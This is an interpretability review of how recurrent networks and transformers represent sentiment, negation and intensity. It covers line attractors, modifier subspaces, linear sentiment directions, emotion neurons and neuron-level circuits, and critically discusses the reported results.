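The studies from 2015 to 2018 looked for single units or filters that handle negation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) instead measured how "not" changes the activations of all of a network's units at once, and how that change affects the network's response to later words. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, almost all the change caused by modifiers lay in a single plane, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other.

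### A line that stores running sentiment

The network is a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which works much like an LSTM but has only one state vector:

$$n_t = \tanh(W_{in}x_t + r_t \odot W_{hn}h_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

The reset gate $r_t$ and update gate $z_t$ behave like an LSTM's gates. The sentiment score is a weighted sum of the units after the last word, $w^\top h + b$.

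To classify a long review, a network needs a running total of the sentiment so far. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Line Attractor Dynamics in Recurrent Networks for Sentiment Classification*, found that recurrent classifiers store this total as a position along a line in the space of hidden states, which has one dimension per unit. When the input is blank, most states move, but states on the line barely change. States near the line drift back to it, so it is called a line attractor. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along the line. Aitken, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, applied similar tools to a wider range of text classification tasks.

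To find the line, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for states $h$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the network's update and 0 stands for blank input. They started from 10,000 states that the network had reached on test reviews.

A network that only added up sentiment along a line would be equivalent to a bag of words, a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order. The GRU also uses word order, since shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered its accuracy by about 4 percentage points from 95.84%. This drop overstates the benefit of word order, because it left the GRU less accurate than a bag of words (93.57%). Presumably, each "not" in the shuffled text acts on whatever words happen to follow it.

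### A toy language with two modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained a GRU on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what each modifier should do. Ordinary words, such as "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", had valences from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubled the valence of the next word, and "not" reversed the valence of the next four. Each review was a random string of 50 words, and the network had to output the running total of the valences after every word. For example, "good" adds 1, "extremely good" adds 2, and "not the the good" subtracts 1.

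The trained network also had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, but modifiers pushed it off the line, where the network responded differently to the next word. The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and four words after "not", the same number of words each modifier was supposed to affect.

Near the line, the network behaves almost linearly, so its activity splits into modes, which are patterns across many units that each fade at their own rate. "Extremely" mainly excited one mode that faded very quickly, and "not" excited a pair that oscillated. Removing the fast mode from the state after "extremely" essentially destroyed the word's effect on "bad". Removing the oscillating pair did the same to the effect of "not" in "not the the the bad".

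### Finding modifiers through the input Jacobian

In real reviews, nobody has labelled the modifiers in advance. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore looked for words that change how the network responds to other words. They measured this response with the input Jacobian, a matrix of slopes:

$$J(h) = \left.\frac{\partial F(h,x)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=0}$$

The matrix has one row per unit and one column per word in the vocabulary. The column for "good" estimates how much "good" would change each unit if it came next while the network was in state $h$.

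To test a word such as "not", they started from a point $h^*$ on the line attractor and ran the network for one step on "not", which gave a new state $h_{\text{not}}$. They then calculated the change in the Jacobian:

$$\Delta J_{\text{not}} = J(h_{\text{not}}) - J(h^*)$$

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured the size of this change for the 10,000 most common words, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Most words changed the Jacobian very little, but a few changed it a lot. They called any word with a norm above 0.1 a modifier. This threshold was arbitrary, but they say their results don't depend much on it.

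The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", which suggests that the method works. It also included "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". "Zero" makes sense because "stars" means something different after "zero" than after "five". "Worst" is harder to explain. It may push the state so far that some gates and tanh functions saturate. That would change the response to later words, even though "worst" doesn't modify them in the linguistic sense.

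The method also makes two approximations. The Jacobian describes the response to a tiny amount of a word, but the network always receives the whole word. In the toy network, the linear estimate of a word's effect on the score was about 92% of the full effect. The researchers also used the same $h^*$ for every measurement, so the results show what "not" does at one level of running sentiment, and it might work differently at the end of a very negative review.

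### The barcode of a modifier

The Jacobian has 90,000 columns, one for every word in the vocabulary, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo summarised each modifier with what they called a barcode. For each of 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words, the barcode gives the change in the word's effect on the sentiment score when the modifier comes before it:

$$\text{barcode}_{\text{not}}(x) = w^\top \Delta J_{\text{not}}\, x$$

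The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" had the opposite effect on both.

Suppose "great" normally adds 1 to the score and "awful" subtracts 1. If the barcode of "not" is −1.2 for "great" and 1.5 for "awful", then after "not", "great" contributes −0.2 and "awful" contributes 0.5. Half the difference between the barcode values ("great" minus "awful") is −1.35. This is the interaction $I$ from the two-by-two design, calculated for the network's score instead of for one unit.

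In the real network, "not" strongly raised the effect of negative words but affected positive words less uniformly. In human ratings, by contrast, negators change positive words more than negative ones. However, the barcode excludes what "not" itself contributes to the score. If "not" subtracted 0.4 in the example above, the total changes would be −1.6 for "great" and 1.1 for "awful", the same asymmetry as in human ratings.

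### Negators and intensifiers in one plane

To see how many kinds of modification the network had learned, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected its states after each modifier. They analyzed these states with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They kept the directions perpendicular to the line attractor, so that a word's own sentiment wouldn't affect the result. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance. In the plane defined by these components, negators such as "not" and "never" lay on one side and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" on the other.

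This figure describes where the states are, and a direction with little variance could still matter to the output. A second calculation addresses that by modelling the Jacobian itself:

$$J(h) \approx J(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\big[m_p^\top(h-h^*)\big]A_p$$

Each $m_p$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the bracket measures how far the modifier has pushed the state along it. The matrix $A_p$ gives the resulting change in the response to each word in the vocabulary. The model is called bilinear because it multiplies a quantity that depends on the modifier by one that depends on the next word. With one, two and three terms, it captured 83%, 96% and 98% of the variation in the Jacobian across the modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the model to the same modifiers, so these percentages measure how far the Jacobians can be compressed, not how well the model predicts Jacobians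 for new modifiers.

The bilinear model also suggests why opposites such as "very" and "not" share a plane. Suppose the model has one term and $A_1$ is proportional to the ordinary response. A word that normally contributes $v$ then contributes $(1+c)v$, where $c$ depends on how far the modifier has pushed the state. "Extremely" might set $c$ to 0.5, which increases every word's contribution by half. "Not" might set it to −1.5, which turns $v$ into $-0.5v$. Intensification and negation would then both work by changing $c$.

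Such a simple control could get "not very good" wrong. If the effects of "not" and "very" simply added, "very" would cancel part of "not" and could leave the phrase weakly positive, but human raters rate "not very" about as negative as "not". The real network is nonlinear and has two main directions, so it may avoid this error. A barcode for "not very" would show whether it does.

### How long the effect of "not" lasts

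After a modifier, the state drifts back to the line. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured this drift by giving the network blank input after the modifier and fitting an exponential decay. The mean time constant was 2.6 words for one component and 4.3 for the other. After $k$ blank words, a fraction $e^{-k/\tau}$ of the push remains, where $\tau$ is the time constant.

The table applies these rates to the single control described above, with $c = -1.5$ immediately after "not". The last two columns give illustrative values, not measurements, showing what happens to a word that would normally contribute 1.

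| Words between "not" and the adjective | Left of the fast component | Left of the slow component | Contribution, fast | Contribution, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 68% | 79% | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 46% | 63% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 21% | 39% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 0.97 | 0.85 |

About 21% of the fast component and 39% of the slow one remain after four words. In this illustration, though, "not" already weakens the adjective instead of reversing it when only two words separate them.

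Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude at one point that modifier effects last for tens of words. This is hard to accept, since by their own time constants at most a tenth of the average push is left after ten words. Elsewhere they describe the scope as a few words, which fits better. In Socher and colleagues' sentence about a film that doesn't care about "any other kind of intelligent humor", the negation would have almost worn off by "intelligent". But real text may sustain or cut short an effect in ways that can't be seen with blank input. For example, a comma or "but" could end the scope of a "not" early.

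The two components had broadly similar barcodes, so they seem to differ mainly in speed. One exception was "stars", which responded strongly to the fast component but not to the slow one. "Zero" and "five" pushed the state only along the fast component, which suits phrases such as "zero stars", where the number comes right before the word it modifies.

### Removing the modifier subspace while the network runs

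To test whether the network needs this movement off the line, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed it. After every word of a review, they subtracted the part of the hidden state that lay in the modifier subspace, using three components this time:

$$h \leftarrow h - \sum_{p=1}^{3}(m_p^\top h)\,m_p$$

Here, the $m_p$ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. This removal resembles ablating a single unit, but it removes a combination of units. The network could still add up sentiment because the line attractor is perpendicular to the subspace.

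With the subspace removed, the network no longer handled "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" differently from "awesome". Accuracy on the whole test set fell by about 4 percentage points, as much as when the words were shuffled. Removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect.

This is much stronger evidence than the heatmaps of 2015 or the filters of 2018, but the baseline was easy to beat. The network's activity probably varies very little along three random directions, so removing them would rarely change much. A fairer comparison would remove directions along which activity varies as much as it does in the modifier subspace. As with shuffling, the drop is larger than the GRU's whole advantage over a bag of words, so removing the subspace probably disrupts something besides negation and intensity.

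The GRU emphasizes a review's opening words. Its learned starting state lies off the line attractor and has a barcode resembling that of "extremely". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo disrupted this emphasis by removing only the starting state's component in the modifier plane, the network classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly, or 0.17%. Removing the starting state's component in a random plane had no effect on accuracy.

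Words at the end of a review also affect the score more, through a separate mechanism. A sentiment word changes the score sharply at first, and part of the change fades over about 50 words. For the last words of a review, that part hasn't had time to fade. Adding 50 blank words to the end of every review removed this extra effect. The network then classified 20 fewer test reviews correctly, too few to show much, although it also classified 1,000 fewer training reviews correctly. Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment with "Wonderful" produced a far larger effect, but in a different network and with a word chosen to contradict the text.

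### A bag of words with modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also checked whether the mechanism is enough to explain the GRU's accuracy. They built it into a bag of words by hand, with this score:

$$\sum_t\Big(\beta[t] + \sum_{p=1}^{3} g_p[t]\,\beta^{p}_{\text{mod}}[t]\Big) + b$$

The ordinary weight of the word at position $t$ is $\beta[t]$. The number $g_p[t]$ measures how strongly earlier modifiers still act at that position and decays exponentially after each of 400 modifiers. The weights $\beta^p_{\text{mod}}$ represent how a modifier changes each word. Simpler versions leave out these extra weights or add emphasis at the start and end of the text. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

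| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With those modifiers and start and end emphasis | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |
| Simple recurrent network | 92.96 | 89.55 |

On Yelp, the fullest version closes 2.06 points of the 2.27-point gap between the bag of words and the GRU, or about 91%. Rescaling the ordinary weights closes about half the gap. The rest of the improvement comes mostly from letting a modifier affect each word differently, which agrees with the finding that human ratings of "never good" and "never easy" don't follow the same rule.

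The IMDB results don't support the same conclusion. The GRU beat the plain bag of words by only 0.16 points, so it had almost no advantage to explain. The extended bag of words beat the GRU by more than a point. Accounting for modifiers clearly helps classify film reviews, but the GRU seems to have learned little from them. The LSTM beat the plain bag of words by 2.12 points, and the extended bag of words made up about 60% of that gap.

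The LSTM trained on Yelp had a similar modifier subspace. The simple recurrent network had none, hardly changed its response to "awesome" or "awful" after a modifier, and did no worse on shuffled text. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect this is because simple networks are hard to train, since such a network could implement the same mechanism in principle.

### Why adding word scores can't reverse polarity

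The bilinear model multiplies two quantities, which lets it reverse sentiment in ways that a sum of word scores cannot. If "not" always adds the same amount $s(\text{not})$, that amount must be negative to make "not good" negative when "good" is positive, but it must be positive to make "not bad" positive when "bad" is negative, so no value works for both. In the two-by-two design, a sum always has an interaction of exactly zero.

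Sun, Li and Lu (2023) trained small networks on treebank phrases in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* and saw this failure directly. "Not" occurred 2,086 times in negative examples and 813 times in positive ones, so a one-layer self-attention network gave it a negative score. The network scored "not" plus a positive adjective correctly, but it scored "not" plus a negative adjective as more negative than the adjective alone. A convolutional network showed a similar pattern. A network that multiplied the vectors of neighbouring words handled both cases correctly.

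Sun and colleagues explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the self-attention network learns how often each word occurs with each label, and the multiplying network learns the same for each pair of words. Their formula for the multiplying network counts only exact matches, so the network would learn nothing about "not bad" from "not awful". The theory explains how multiplication can store the sentiment of a word pair, but not how a network learns a general effect of "not". It also does not cover deep transformers.

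Negation requires an interaction between the negating word and the word it negates. Explicit multiplication is a direct way to produce one, but a network does not strictly need it, because tanh units and ReLU filters can also respond to combinations of words.

For recurrent networks, Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, showed where this interaction appears. They approximated the update as

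$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

where $g(x_t)$ is a vector and $A(x_t)$ a matrix, both determined by the current word. For "not good", this gives $g(\text{good}) + A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$. The first part is the contribution of "good" alone, and the second depends on both words. Longer texts produce one such term for every sequence of words that ends at the current position. Little seems to be lost in the approximation on short film reviews. Networks that Sun and Lu trained with only this simplified update were 85.3% accurate in the GRU version, compared with 84.9% for a full GRU.

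The matrix $A$ also shows why gates help. In a simple recurrent network, the current word affects $A$ only through the slope of tanh, which lies between 0 and 1. An adjective can therefore weaken a unit's response to an earlier "not" but can't change its sign. In a GRU, one term of $A$ contains $\tanh(W_{in}x_t)$, which can be positive or negative. The same "not" can then lower a unit's activation before "good" and raise it before "bad".

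Sun and Lu tested this on 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives. In the GRU and LSTM, the term for "not" plus an adjective usually had the opposite polarity to the adjective. The simplified version of the simple recurrent network failed on negative adjectives. All the gated models were at first much worse at intensification than at negation. Sun and Lu attribute this to the training data, in which "not" occurred 4,601 times and "very" only 1,729 times. Another reason may be that "very" affects human ratings inconsistently. When they trained the simplified networks on the average of the states at all positions, "very" generally strengthened adjectives and "not" weakened them.

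Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say that negation is better modelled as an additive effect than as a multiplicative one, citing Zhu and colleagues. "Additive" is confusing here because it refers to the shifting rule, which lowers "good" and raises "bad", so it still depends on the adjective's polarity and isn't a sum of word scores. The shifting rule also predicted the human scores barely better than the reversing rule did, so the evidence for it is slight. Plotting barcode values against the words' ordinary effects could show which rule the GRU is closer to, because only the reversing rule predicts larger changes for stronger words.

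### What per-unit statistics would find

A paired-sentence contrast on this GRU would probably show many units changing after "not", with no single unit responsible for the reversal. Suppose a network has 256 units and a modifier direction gives each a weight of 1/16 or −1/16. If "not" moves the state by 3.2 along this direction, every unit changes by 0.2. With enough sentence pairs, nearly all of them would pass a significance test, but holding any one at its normal value would undo only 1/256 of the movement, or about 0.4%. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't report how evenly their directions are spread across the units, but the method doesn't force a direction to line up with a single unit.

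A unit with a large weight in the shared plane should change in one direction after "not" and in the other after "extremely". Separate searches for negation units and intensity units could therefore return largely the same units, which researchers might label "negation" in one study and "intensity" in another.

Which units stand out also depends on the word at which activations are recorded. Right after "not", the units that carry the push should show a large negation effect, as unit N does in the toy network. At the adjective, the units whose response to it changes should show a large interaction. These two sets of units can differ. In the bilinear model, the directions $m_p$ determine which units carry the push, and the rows of the matrices $A_p$ determine which units respond differently to the next word.

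## Sentiment in transformers: single neurons and directions

In the GRU trained on Yelp reviews, "not" pushed the hidden state in a direction that combined many units. Transformers seem to represent sentiment itself in a similar way. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found one direction in the residual stream that captures most of a text's sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), covers more models. Other researchers look for single neurons that respond to particular emotions, but it's less clear how much the models rely on those neurons.

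### Finding the direction

A direction $\theta$ is a vector of weights, one for each unit of the residual stream, scaled to length 1. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the results gives one number per token, $\theta \cdot r$, which Tigges and colleagues call the sentiment activation.

To find $\theta$, they wrote short film reviews from a template with gaps for an adjective and a verb, and filled the gaps with either two positive or two negative words. They then recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones:

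$$\theta \propto \bar r^{+} - \bar r^{-}$$

This is the mean-difference score $D_j$, calculated for every unit at once. The method uses each unit's difference as its weight instead of ranking the units and keeping the best.

Logistic regression also gives one weight per unit. K-means divides the vectors into two clusters without using the labels, and principal component analysis takes the first principal component of the vectors. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts $\theta$ until changing the activations along it has the largest possible effect on the model's next-word predictions.

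In GPT-2 small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.73 or more, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 to any of them. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five approximate the same direction. The directions are less similar in some other models. In StableLM-3B, for example, the k-means and DAS directions had a similarity of 0.30, which is far above chance but too low to treat them as the same direction.

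The weights are spread across many units, and the architecture gives no reason to expect otherwise. If we rotated every residual vector and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model's output would stay the same, but each unit would hold a mixture of the old ones. Rotating MLP neurons would change the output, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Per-unit statistics are therefore better justified for MLP neurons than for units of the residual stream.

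Tigges and colleagues also tested the direction on ordinary web text, comparing its classifications with GPT-4's labels for the 0.1% of tokens with the highest sentiment activations and the 0.1% with the lowest. In GPT-2 small, the two matched for 81% to 91% of these tokens, depending on the method. In layers 1 to 11 of the same model, k-means clusters fitted to adjectives correctly classified all unseen verbs, but only 55% to 84% of adverbs in a different template.

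### Swapping and removing sentiment

To test whether a model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped sentiment activations between texts, a form of activation patching. If $r$ is the vector at one position in a positive text and $r'$ is its counterpart in a negative text, they replaced $r$ with

$$r - (\theta \cdot r)\,\theta + (\theta \cdot r')\,\theta$$

If the sentiment activation is 2 in the first text and −2 in the second, it changes from 2 to −2, and everything perpendicular to $\theta$ stays the same.

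They did this in Pythia-1.4b, on the toy reviews and on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They used only treebank phrases that the model already classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of predictions that flipped between positive and negative at each method's best layer.

| Method | Toy reviews | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
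| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Principal components | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Only DAS learns a direction from a toy template that flips more than half of real phrases. This is impressive, but DAS selects the direction for its effect on the output. The percentages for the toy reviews are all multiples of 1/22, so that test may have used as few as 22 prompts.

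The best direction for reading sentiment isn't necessarily the best for changing it. On the web text in GPT-2 small, the logistic regression direction agreed with GPT-4 most often and the DAS direction least often. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar mismatch when they ranked single units. The comparison is rough because it involves two models, and in Gemma-2B the DAS direction was slightly better than the others at reading sentiment as well.

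DAS can also search for two or three directions together. With three, the share of treebank predictions that flipped fell from 53.5% to 39.4%. The extra directions probably fitted details of the toy reviews. This supports the idea that the sentiment shared across tasks is close to one-dimensional.

Tigges and colleagues then removed the direction in Pythia-2.8b by setting the sentiment activation to its average at every token and layer. On treebank sentences that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, it fell from 100% to 57%. Removing random directions instead lowered accuracy on the treebank sentences by less than one percentage point.

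As with the GRU, random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Removing the direction at every token also removes it at the last one, where the model is about to output "positive" or "negative", so part of the drop may come from erasing the answer rather than the sentiment of the review.

### Sentiment stored at punctuation and names

Removing the direction only at commas avoids that problem, and it still reduced treebank accuracy from 100% to 82%. A comma expresses no sentiment, so the model must have moved sentiment information there from earlier words. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector reduced accuracy to 81%, so nearly all the information at the commas that mattered for this task lay along that one direction.

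Tigges and colleagues call this storage of sentiment at neutral words the summarization motif. They studied it with stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. The model has to predict how one of the two feels about an invitation. To see which positions carry the sentiment, they swapped the vectors that attention heads copy from each position, without changing how strongly the heads attended to it.

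| Positions swapped | Pythia-2.8b | Mistral-7b | Qwen-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases before the commas | −38% | −16% | −32% |
| Commas and full stops | −37% | −100% | −36% |
| All positions | −75% | −155% | −145% |

The percentages show the change in the model's preference for the correct sentiment over the wrong one. In Pythia-2.8b, the words and punctuation contribute about equally, and their separate effects add up to the total effect. In Qwen-7b, the separate effects add up to 68%, less than half of the total effect. Each seems to compensate when the other is changed in this model, so changing either one alone understates its importance.

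Punctuation matters more when the sentiment is further away. In Pythia-2.8b, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the words before them when no extra text followed each character's first sentence, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed it.

A model can also store sentiment at the token for a name. When "John" appears again at the end of a story, some attention heads move information from the comma after "John hates parties" to the repeated name and to "feels". Later heads move it to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. In GPT-2 small, which was tested on the toy reviews, the second "movie" plays a similar role.

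Recording activations only at the adjective would miss this stored sentiment. The 2017 sentiment unit also often changed most at the ends of sentences, so it is worth measuring activations at punctuation separately in both recurrent networks and transformers.

### Negated words change sign between layers

Tigges and colleagues tracked sentiment activations through the layers of GPT-2 small on phrases such as "You never fail" and "I don't like you". In the first couple of layers, "fail" had a negative activation and "like" a positive one, but both had changed sign a few layers later. The effect of negation develops across layers at a single word here, rather than from word to word as in a recurrent network.

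In the preprint's 27 examples, the logistic regression direction showed a change of sign between layers 1 and 10 in 100% of cases, the k-means and DAS directions in 96%, the mean difference in 89%, and principal components in 78%.

The median "flip size" was 69% of the initial activation for k-means, 86% for logistic regression and 107% for DAS. These figures presumably compare the size of the new activation with that of the old one, because a change of sign requires a total change of more than 100%. If so, the k-means result is close to Kiritchenko and Mohammad's human ratings, in which "not" would reverse "good" to about 72% of its original strength. The match is only rough, because the 27 examples include negated negative words and the results vary widely by method.

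Comparing paired sentences would give better evidence. If the activation of "fail" also rose between layers in "You often fail", part of the change would not be due to "never". Phrases such as "don't doubt it" may also be common enough for the model to have learned them as single units. Some MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that write to the sentiment direction do respond to particular negated phrases.

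### Emotion neurons across languages

A single scale from negative to positive can't capture the differences between joy, anger and fear. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found that language models represent emotions as directions in a low-dimensional space, and that this representation is spread across many layers. Other researchers have asked whether single units specialise in one emotion.

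*Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) studies XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, fine-tuned to label English sentences as neutral or as expressing joy, love, anger, fear or sadness. The paper tests the fine-tuned model on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. Its "neurons" are the 768 units of the layer-11 vector at the classification token, not MLP neurons.

The study standardised each unit's activations within each language, then averaged them for each emotion. It treated the units whose activations varied most across emotions as likely emotion neurons. A "polyglot" unit had an activation above 0.5 for the same emotion in all four languages, while a "monolingual" unit had a high activation in only one.

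About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units were polyglot and 35% were monolingual. If these are percentages of all 768 units, they amount to about 115 polyglot and 269 monolingual units. Arabic had 111 monolingual units, Japanese 98 and Slovenian 13, so a total of 269 would leave about 47 for Dutch. Polyglot units were more common for fear and joy than for love.

The threshold exaggerates the differences between languages. A unit with an average of 0.55 in Arabic and 0.45 in the other three would count as monolingual, although it behaves almost identically in all four. The overall patterns of activation were similar, with correlations of 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch. The threshold also excludes units with strongly negative averages, which could carry just as much information.

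Chance produces some monolingual units too. The average of $m$ standardised activations has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. For an emotion with 25 sentences in one language, the standard error is 0.2, so we'd expect about five of 768 unselective units to exceed 0.5 by chance. A unit is much less likely to exceed 0.5 in all four languages by chance, so the polyglot units are the more convincing finding.

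Singh and colleagues also plotted each unit's variance for two of the emotions. Joy had moderate peaks across many units, while sadness had a few sharp ones, which they took as a sign that a few specialised units encode sadness. But if the plots show variance among sentences with the same label, a sharp peak means that the unit responds differently to different sad sentences, whereas a reliable sadness detector should have a high average activation and low variance across them.

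The study didn't ablate or amplify any of these units, so we don't know whether the classifier needs them. The classifier's F1 scores, averaged over the six labels, were a modest 0.35 to 0.44 in the four languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence that emotion neurons from one language often fail to generalise to others, but the high correlations complicate that interpretation.

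Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected neurons for each emotion in three models that process speech, then intervened on them. Switching off the neurons for one emotion harmed recognition of that emotion much more than of the others, and amplifying them biased the models towards it. A set of emotion neurons should have specific effects like these, though the results concern speech rather than written text.

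*Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic dialogues to identify a distinct group of neurons for each of six basic emotions. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroed the top-ranked MLP neurons in every layer and measured how far the residual stream still pointed in an emotion's direction. Zeroing two or four neurons per layer lowered this score sharply, but zeroing more, up to 128, barely changed it further. A few neurons per layer therefore contribute much more than the rest, though even two per layer makes 64 neurons in a 32-layer model. The score does not measure the emotion expressed in the output.

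Zheng, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) that ordinary neuron masking can have counterintuitive effects, which makes it hard to verify what a neuron does.

### Activation spectroscopy

One source of confusion is that changing a neuron alone can have a different effect from changing it together with others. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, developed a method for finding sets of neurons that matter jointly. They reduce each neuron $i$ to $x_i = 1$ or $x_i = -1$ and write the network's output as a sum over all possible sets $S$ of neurons:

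$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ measures how strongly the output depends on the product of the values in the set.

Negation shows why sets of neurons can matter. Suppose neuron $x_1$ is 1 when "not" is present, neuron $x_2$ is 1 when the adjective is positive, and each is −1 otherwise. If "not" completely reverses the sentiment, so that "good" and "not bad" score 0.6 and "bad" and "not good" score −0.6, then the score is $f = -0.6\,x_1x_2$. Each neuron alone has a coefficient of zero, and the pair has a coefficient of −0.6. The pair's coefficient is half the interaction $I$ from the two-by-two design, so the method extends that statistic to sets of any size.

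A layer has too many possible sets of neurons to check one by one, so Reing and colleagues use a search algorithm that discards whole groups of sets with small coefficients. They count only activation patterns that occur on real data, and they filter out neurons that duplicate others already in a set.

They applied the method to layer 10 of RoBERTa, a transformer fine-tuned to classify fine-grained emotions, and found important sets of up to four neurons. In 6,400 training sentences, they then set the active neurons in these sets to zero and the inactive ones to their averages. In 32.4% of the sentences, changing at least one of the sets altered the predicted emotion. They give no figure for random sets, and some of these changes may be between similar emotions.

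In one sentence about an enjoyable horror podcast, changing neuron 700 alone altered the predicted sentiment, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. Changing neuron 761 along with those three did not alter it either. The researchers suggest that 436 and 744 counteract 700, and call this preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters.

The result could also occur if the neurons' effects simply add, without any interaction. Suppose the predicted emotion leads its nearest rival by 0.3, and changing neuron 700 reduces the lead by 0.5, so the rival wins. If changing neurons 436 and 744 adds 0.4 to the lead, changing all three leaves a lead of 0.2, and the prediction stays the same. One test is to compare the change in output scores from changing all three neurons with the sum of the changes from changing each one separately.

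Such disagreements between the effects of single neurons and of sets occurred in only 0.96% of cases, or about 61 sentences if the percentage refers to sentences. The example still shows why an ablation that leaves the prediction unchanged isn't evidence that every neuron in the set is unimportant.

### Circuits of MLP neurons

If related neurons can cancel each other out, researchers may prefer to study other components, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a single concept more often than a neuron does.

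*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the assumption that finding small circuits requires such features. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task. The researchers tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word can be "have" but not "has".

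Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb form. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set every other MLP neuron to its average and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If these preferences are 4.0 and 0.5 and the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed the circuit while keeping everything else, which should make the ratio fall to near 0.

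Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which combines the activations of its neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which multiplies each neuron's change in activation by a slope from a linear approximation of the model, eliminated the remaining disadvantage relative to sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results.

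These counts treat the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two neurons. The attention heads also kept running, so the circuit doesn't fully explain how the model handles agreement. This would matter even more for negation, which depends on attention.

In the other main experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with clear descriptions, including groups for "Texas" and for naming a capital. Changing the strength of one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

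Sentiment differs from agreement and the recall of capitals. The correct verb form usually depends on one noun, while the sentiment of a review depends on many words, some of which conflict. The small circuit for agreement is a reason to look for a circuit that distinguishes "not good" from "also good", but we can't infer how large that circuit would be.

### Intensity in transformers

These studies provide more evidence about polarity and emotion than about intensity. Tigges and colleagues tested negated words but not intensifiers, and Singh and colleagues used emotion labels that don't distinguish "happy" from "extremely happy".

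Tigges and colleagues mention a second direction that responds to both strongly positive and strongly negative words, which hints that it measures the strength of sentiment. The tests for single intensity units would also show whether it does.

On the web text, words in the middle of the sentiment direction were mostly neutral, rather than ranging gradually from mildly to strongly positive. This suggests that the sentiment activation is a poor measure of degree, at least in the first layer. "Very" may not yet have affected the following adjective in that layer, so researchers should test later layers too. Unlike a tanh unit, the residual stream has no fixed ceiling, which should make differences between strong phrases easier to see.

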